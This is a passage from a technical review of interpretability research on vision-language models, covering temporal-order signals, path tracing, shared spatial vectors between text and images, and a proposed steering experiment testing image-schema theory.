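Familiar events also give clues to direction. When Rahman showed models a construction time-lapse running backwards, which looks like a demolition, they described a building going up. In six of seven models, 59 to 75% of the errors on such reversed clips matched the original forward event, compared with about 37% expected by chance. A plain shape crossing a plain background has no such clue, so it is a cleaner test of motion.

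### Whether the order signal fades

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, ran three models on 50 videos and their reversed versions, and compared the last token's activations:

difference = |h(forward) − h(reversed)| / |h(forward)|

The difference, measured relative to activation size, peaked in the middle to late layers and then declined. The peak was much smaller when the question was whether the video was filmed indoors, so the peak depends on the question being about time. Shin and colleagues conclude that the models encode temporal order, but that this information is lost before they answer. However, activation vectors get longer with depth, so the relative difference can fall even if the absolute difference does not.

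They took the difference vector at its peak and either added it to or subtracted it from the last token in later layers. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TempCompass, in percentage points.

| Question | Accuracy without edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an object | 77.2% | +6.6 | −36.3 |
| Order of events | 75.8% | +3.9 | −27.4 |
| Direction | 59.1% | +2.3 | −12.6 |
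| Speed | 59.2% | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Subtracting the vector pushes the model towards its state for the reversed video, and the large drops show that the vector can control answers about order. Restoring the signal fixed few of the direction errors, so the signal's fading probably isn't their main cause.

### Lines, mazes and routes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns direction or order in time, and only Lee and colleagues isolate direction from other cues. There is much less evidence on whole paths. The main study of how VLMs represent paths internally, *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used lines in still images, with no movement. It measured the models' internals but did not intervene on them.

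The model had to follow a line from a given start and name the coloured dots on it in order. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Hong and colleagues trained probes on the image patch of the current dot, one to identify that dot's colour and one to identify the colour of the next dot along the line. The last column gives the best result from any vision encoder layer.

| Other lines nearby | Lines traced correctly | Probe for current dot | Probe for next dot |
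|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

Nearby lines already weaken the encoder's information about where the path continues. But the model traced every isolated line correctly, even though the probe found the next dot only 57.0% of the time, so the model must also get the continuation from elsewhere. When the second line appears, the probe's accuracy declines only modestly, while the model's tracing accuracy collapses.

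In another test, tracing accuracy was 99.7% when nearby lines differed from the target in angle and colours, and 76.7% when they ran parallel to it with matching colours. With the parallel, matching lines, attention in parts of the encoder also favoured the correct next dot over competing dots by a smaller margin. No one altered that attention to test whether the tracing would change.

A model can answer a question about a path correctly without following the path. On a spiral, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 94.7% to 20.3% as the turns moved closer together, while people stayed near 99%. Reasoning raised the lower score by 55.5 points, but the model's text described rings and how they connect instead of tracing the line. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports something similar for pictures of mazes, which models convert into a grid of text and search step by step.

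*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which transformers other than VLMs, trained to solve mazes, developed internal representations of which cells connect. These connections determine which routes are possible, but not which one a traveller took.

The closest test of whether models represent the source and goal of a movement is Rahman's set of questions about whether a video goes from scene A to scene B or from B to A. With reversed frames and original position codes, Qwen3-VL named the reversed transition 69% of the time, while Molmo2 named the original one 85 to 88% of the time. A model can answer these questions from the order of the scenes alone, without linking a moving object to either place. Testing the path would require two videos in which a ball travels from the same starting point to a cup, passing over a vase in one and rolling in front of it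 in the other. Swapping activations between the videos should change only the answer about how the ball got to the cup.

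## Whether spatial structure carries concepts between text and images

The sentence "The ball rolled off the plate and into the cup" describes the same path as a short video of the event. A VLM processes both in one language model, so it could represent them in the same way. Researchers make three separate claims about this:

- **Similar geometry:** the vectors for relations such as "left" and "above" have the same arrangement whether the scene comes from text or from an image.
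- **Shared vectors:** the model uses the same vector for "left" in both cases.
- **Transfer through learning:** training on images improves spatial reasoning about text, or the reverse.

An invented example shows how similar geometry can exist without shared vectors. Suppose that activations have four components.

| Relation | Vector when the scene is in text | Vector when the scene is in an image |
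|---|---|---|
| Left | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Below | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
| Above | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In both columns, "left" is the exact opposite of "right" and at right angles to "above", so the geometry is identical. But the text and image vectors for "left" have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the text vector to an activation from an image run would change only the first component, which this model doesn't use for images.

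In general, two sets of vectors have the same geometry if some rotation R turns one into the other:

v(image) = R v(text)

Shared vectors are the special case in which R changes nothing. To test whether text and images share a geometry, researchers can compare the angles and distances among text vectors with those among image vectors. To test whether they share the vectors themselves, researchers can fit a probe on text and apply it to images without refitting, then use a vector derived from text to steer answers about images. To test what a model learns from images, they need to train models that differ only in whether they see images, and compare them on text.

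### Spatial geometry from text alone

Any spatial geometry in a language model trained only on text must come from language. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested for such geometry through the models' answers. They wrote small grid worlds as text, with a symbol marking one cell, and gave GPT-3 and smaller models a few grids labelled with direction words. The largest model could then label new grids, even with direction words that the examples hadn't used. It had evidently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

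Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for the geometry in the activations, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. They used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six relations. If the model has a simple spatial geometry, opposite relations should have opposite vectors, and combined relations should be sums:

v(right) ≈ −v(left)

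v(above and left) ≈ v(above) + v(left)

Linear probes identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 in all three layers tested. The test sentences used objects absent from the probes' training data, so memorising objects doesn't explain the accuracy. But every sentence contains the relation word, so a probe applied to a later token could succeed by detecting a trace of a word such as "above", even if the model doesn't represent the spatial layout.

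The table shows how close the probes' directions came to being opposites in layer 24. A value of 1 means exact opposites and 0 means right angles. (The paper reports these values as cosines, so it presumably reversed one vector of each pair first.)

| Pair | All components of the activations | After reduction to three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Above and below | 0.45 | 0.98 |
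| In front and behind | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The reduction uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which a set of vectors differs most and discards the rest. This can make vectors look more opposed than they are. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Along the direction in which they differ, (1, −1), their positions are about 0.71 and −0.71, which are exact opposites. The same happens with any two vectors of equal length.

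PCA doesn't guarantee this result when it reduces six vectors to three dimensions, so the neat pairing reflects something in the model. But in the full activations, only left and right are close to opposite. In layer 20 of another model, Qwen3-1.7B, even left and right reached only 0.17 before PCA, compared with 0.98 after it.

The results for combined relations are similar. The vector for "diagonally above and to the right" had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right", and 0.99 after PCA. But the sentence contains both words, so traces of the words themselves would also produce a vector similar to this sum.

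Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's answers. They added a relation's vector to the last token just before the model named an object's direction, and counted how often it named the added relation.

| Added relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several words. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, almost never worked. Where steering did work, the added vector may only have made a word such as "above" more likely. Kang and colleagues used questions about distance to check for this in VLMs, but the text-only experiment has no such check.

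This evidence doesn't cover topological relations. Tehenan and colleagues say that "inside" should be at right angles to "above", but they tested only six relations, all projective. Even a right angle would reveal little, because unrelated vectors with thousands of components are nearly always close to perpendicular.

A stricter test would use sentences that imply a relation without naming it. For example, "The book is left of the cup, and the cup is left of the lamp" implies that the lamp is right of the book without using the word "right".

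### The same scenes as pictures and as descriptions

Song, Paperno and Gatt came closer to this in their study of targets and reference objects. They presented each scene in three ways: as a picture to a VLM, as a written description to the same VLM with a blank white image, and as a description to the VLM's backbone, the language model it was built from. A typical description said that three objects were arranged from left to right and then listed them, so the order of the list gave each object's position, rather than a relation word next to its name. Other descriptions listed the objects from right to left, so an object's place in the scene didn't always match its place in the sentence.

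Pictures and descriptions each had their own location vectors, derived from the object words in the question. The left, middle and right vectors were in the correct order for both. Swapping the two objects' location vectors reversed most answers about pictures and many answers about descriptions. The table shows accuracy on the synthetic scenes before any edit, and how often the swap in the best layer reversed the preferred answer.

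| Model | Input | Accuracy | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | picture | 99.2% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | description | 63.8% | 53.6% |
| Its backbone | description | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | picture | 100% | 93.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | description | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Its backbone | description | 85.8% | 65.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | picture | 100% | 87.5% |
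| Pixtral-12B | description | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| Its backbone | description | 75.6% | 46.4% |

Random vectors of the same length had much weaker effects. That comparison matters most for the LLaVA and Pixtral backbones, whose reversal rates are below 50%.

The information also followed a similar path. When the two objects had swapped places in the description, copying the activations of their names from the original description restored the original answer in up to about 95% of cases in a VLM and 73% in a backbone. The influence then moved from the names to the object words in the question and on to the last token, as it had with pictures.

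These results support the claim of similar geometry and show that the vectors affect answers in each case. They don't show that the vectors are shared, because Song, Paperno and Gatt estimated a separate set for each kind of input and never added a vector from one kind to a run on another. The invented model with four components would have produced the same pattern. Testing whether the vectors are shared would take only a small experiment, using the vectors already estimated.

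*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies steering vectors derived from text to questions about images. The team derived the vectors from the text-only backbones of several VLMs and added them while the VLMs answered the questions. Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relation questions rose by up to 7.3 points.

So vectors derived from text can affect how a VLM handles images. But raising accuracy is different from reversing an answer. A vector might raise accuracy by making the model rely more on spatial information in general, which would correct mistakes about left and right equally. Showing that "left" has a shared vector would require the text-derived vector for "left" to push answers about images towards "left", and its opposite to push them towards "right".

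Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, give a reason to expect that VLMs share spatial structure only partly between text and images. They gave VLMs the same kinds of task in text and in images, including questions about spatial order, and identified the attention heads and other components that each version needed. The two sets of components were largely different but did similar jobs. Most of the differences were in how the models processed the image or text itself, not in the later steps. The image activations came to resemble the text activations only in later layers. Copying image activations from later layers back into earlier ones closed, on average, about a third of the accuracy gap between the two versions.

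Text and images could still share vectors for relations, because different components can write the same vector. But comparing text and images at the same layer could miss these shared vectors if, for example, a text vector from layer 10 matches an image vector from layer 20.

### Features and classifiers that work on both

Sparse autoencoders, which Mannes and colleagues used to find position features in vision encoders, offer another way to look for shared vectors. They approximate an activation x as

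x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is the fixed vector of one feature, most of the weights z are zero, and b is an offset. If the same feature is active for a picture of a dog and for the word "dog", then both activations contain the same vector d, in different amounts.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found overlaps of this kind in LLaVA-1.5 when it processed the same concept as text and as an image. They describe the evidence as qualitative and preliminary. An overlap between a picture and a noun doesn't necessarily extend to relations, because a feature for "dog" can help identify an object without indicating which side it is on. To support a spatial claim, researchers would need to find a feature that is active for "left of" in both text and images, and show that removing it changes answers in both.

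Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested vision encoders without a language model attached. They printed words as images in various fonts and sizes. Then they trained a linear classifier to recognise objects in photographs and tested it, without refitting, on images of the objects' names, and vice versa. The classifier could succeed only if the encoder represented the photographs and the printed names along some of the same directions.

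In an encoder from the CLIP family with about a billion parameters, this transfer began to rise noticeably only after about 90% of the layers. The encoder's ability to recognise objects in photographs began to rise about 40% of the way through, and its ability to recognise printed words about 60% of the way through. Two encoders of similar size that learned without captions, DINO and MAE, recognised both photographs and printed words but showed almost no transfer between them. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters showed some transfer, but it had also trained on four times as many images as the smaller DINO models.

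Relations were harder than objects. Karki and colleagues composed scenes from pictures of fruit and matched them with printed descriptions such as "apple right of banana". CLIP's deepest layers scored above chance but low overall, and did clearly worse on direction than on number or size. Even the above-chance score may have little to do with direction. If the wrong descriptions name other fruit, a model can rule many of them out by recognising the apple and the banana.

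That result fits CLIP's failure to tell swapped captions apart. It also limits what a VLM can get from a CLIP encoder. The encoder may supply image tokens that share directions with printed words for objects, while the language model has to connect the layout with words such as "right". None of these encoder tests involved editing activations, so they show which directions photographs and printed words share but not whether a VLM uses those directions.

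### Learning from images and answering in text

If a model learns something general about space from images, it should also do better on questions that contain no image. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters per token. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and some on an additional 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned images and documents that mix images with text. The models had no separately trained vision encoder, so they learned about images and text together.

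The spatial test was the text-only part of the SpatialEval benchmark, which presents mazes and maps in writing.

| Active parameters | Text only | With 25 billion image-and-text tokens | With 50 billion | With 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 35.4% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 32.9% | 36.1% | 38.9% |
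| 874 million | 32.7% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 41.4% |

In the four larger sizes, every model whose training included images did better than the text-only model of the same size. Wu and colleagues conclude that spatial structure learned from images carries over to text, and that the advantage grows with size. These results give some support to the first conclusion but little to the second, because the advantage did not rise steadily with size. With 75 billion extra tokens, it was 6.0 points at 340 million parameters, 9.1 at 590 million, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion.

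Scores also fluctuated during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and 36.0% after 250 billion, so part of its final disadvantage comes from when training stopped. Averaged over the last three published checkpoints, which gives a steadier comparison, the text-only model scores 38.1%, and the models with 25, 50 and 75 billion extra tokens score 39.2%, 36.3% and 42.2%. The model with the most image data keeps an advantage of 4.1 percentage points. The advantage shrinks to 1.1 points with the least image data, and the model in between scores 1.8 points below the text-only model.

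A general improvement could explain some of what remains. The largest model's average over 16 text benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 46.0% with 75 billion extra tokens. Its score on MBPP+, a programming test, rose by 5.5 points, as much as its score on mazes and maps, but its score on BBH, another reasoning benchmark, fell from 45.0% to 40.8%. So changes of four or five points on a single benchmark seem to occur for reasons unrelated to space.

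The comparison also changes more than the presence of images. All the models received the same amount of ordinary text, but those with image data also learned to predict the text in captions and documents. Captions describe scenes and often name locations, so a model might improve on written mazes because it trained on more sentences like these. The models with image data also trained on up to 30% more tokens.

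The largest model's lower score with images is a further reason for doubt. It scored 34.3% on SpatialEval with images and 41.4% on the text-only questions, though the two scores may cover different mixtures of questions. A model that had learned to navigate from images and then applied the skill to text should do at least as well with images.

Two extra training runs would separate these explanations. One would use the same captions and documents without the images, to measure what the additional text contributes. The other would keep the images but shuffle the patches within each one, which removes most of the layout but keeps much of the information about objects. If the gain comes from spatial structure, it should shrink in both runs.

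Song, Paperno and Gatt tested VLMs that each started from a text-only backbone, which allows a rougher comparison. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B share a backbone, which correctly answered 85.8% of the questions about synthetic scene descriptions. InternVL3.5-8B scored 94.7% on these questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.1%. On written descriptions of the What'sUp photographs, both improved on the backbone's 64.2%, scoring 85.2% and 80.5% respectively. The 14B version of InternVL3.5 scored 88.3% on those descriptions, slightly below its backbone's 90.5%.

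Vision-language training therefore sometimes comes with better answers about written scenes, but not reliably. Developers also train VLMs on more text and on following instructions, which may matter more than the images. Some backbones had an obvious problem that this extra training might fix. The LLaVA-1.5 backbones answered nearly every synthetic question with "left" or "above", so they scored exactly 50% and never answered both questions in an opposite pair correctly.

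### Image schemas and abstract concepts

Image-schema theory predicts more broadly that spatial structure also organises concepts that have no location. The philosopher Mark Johnson, in *The Body in the Mind* (1987), and the linguist George Lakoff, in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), argued that people build much of their abstract thought on patterns from bodily experience.

| Schema | Spatial use | Abstract use | What carries over |
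|---|---|---|---|
| CONTAINMENT | The keys are in the drawer | She is in trouble | A boundary, with an inside and an outside |
| PATH | He walked to the station | The talks are getting nowhere | A source, a course and a goal |
| VERTICALITY | The balloon rose | Prices rose | Positions on a scale from low to high |

On this view, people apply spatial reasoning, as well as spatial words, to abstract subjects. If a key is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, they conclude that the key is in the drawer. They reason the same way about categories: if a robin belongs to the birds and birds belong to the animals, the robin belongs to the animals.

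Leonard Talmy, a linguist, pointed out that prepositions leave out most of a scene's details. An ant can crawl "across" a palm and a bus can drive "across" a country, although the sizes, shapes and speeds differ greatly. What the preposition keeps is close to an image schema. Jean Mandler, a developmental psychologist, proposed that such schemas come from simple descriptions, such as containment and motion along a path, that infants extract from what they see before they learn to talk. If she is right, children attach words to a structure they already have from perception.

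A VLM could link price with height simply because English uses "rise" for both balloons and prices. A model trained only on text would make the same link. Finding that "expensive" lies near "high" in a VLM's activations therefore doesn't show whether the link comes from image schemas or from ordinary word use. Concepts whose usual words don't name a direction are better test cases.

In *Language Is Spatial* (2001), Daniel Richardson, Michael Spivey and colleagues showed people 30 verbs, some concrete, such as "push" and "lift", and others abstract, such as "respect" and "argue with". Each verb described a circle acting on a square, and people chose among four diagrams with arrows pointing up, down, left or right. In a second task, people made their own diagrams.

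People tended to agree, even about abstract verbs. For example, they generally treated arguing as horizontal and respecting as vertical. This agreement is evidence that the verbs have shared spatial associations. But the task required a spatial answer, so people could have worked out a suitable arrow on the spot. Their agreement doesn't show that they use the vertical axis when they simply think about respect.

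Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, repeated this experiment and two related ones with models in place of people. The models' choices correlated with people's, even for language models that had never received images. The language models' answers were more extreme than people's. The correlations were weaker for the VLMs than for the language models.

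That last result counts against the idea that images supply the missing bodily experience, because the VLMs should then have been closer to people. The evidence is weak, since the models differed in much more than access to images, and the 2024 models are well behind current ones. The text-only results also show that a model can learn the associations from language alone, or perhaps from published accounts of the experiments. Most importantly, the comparison used the models' outputs, so it didn't test whether "respect" and "above" share anything in the activations.

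### An intervention that would test the whole chain

Published work on image schemas in VLMs doesn't yet seem to include such an internal test. One for VERTICALITY could use the tools that researchers have already applied to locations, in a single VLM:

1. Ask about pictures of an object high or low in the scene. Average the object word's activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other to get a picture vector for "up".
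2. Do the same with descriptions that imply height without naming a vertical relation, such as "The cup is on the fifth shelf and the plate is on the second". This gives a text vector.
3. Add the text vector to object words in questions about pictures, and the picture vector to object words in questions about descriptions. Use the natural size of the difference, and try vectors from several layers.
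4. Add both vectors to words for quantities, as in "The price of bread changed last year. Is bread cheaper or more expensive now?"

The questions in step 3 should use lettered options in random order, so that a vector can't succeed just by making the word "above" more likely. If vectors from text work on images and vectors from images work on text, the model uses at least part of the same code for height in both. If each works only on its own kind of input, the two codes have similar geometry at most.

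In step 4, the picture vector should push the answer towards "more expensive". The basic controls are a random vector and a vector for "right". A further control uses a patient's fever to separate height from approval, since English speakers also talk about good things as "up" but a higher fever is worse. A vector for "more" should make the model answer that the fever has increased and the patient is doing badly, while a vector for "good" should make it answer that the patient is doing well.

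Researchers could test whether the model normally relies on the vertical vector for such answers by removing its direction from the activations and asking about prices that the text does specify. If VERTICALITY organises quantity in the model, those answers should get worse, while answers about the colour of the bread should stay the same.

To test CONTAINMENT, researchers would need to derive a vector from scenes that differ only in the container's boundary. They could then add it to the model's representation of a person's name in questions about membership, such as whether Anna still belongs to a club. For PATH, they could derive the vector from the source and goal of a moving ball, then ask the model which stage a negotiation has reached.

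Running the same tests on the VLM's backbone, with only the text vectors, would help show what images contribute. If a text vector for height already changes the backbone's answers about prices, the model didn't need images to learn the connection. If the effect appears only after training with images, and not after training with their captions alone, the images contributed to it.
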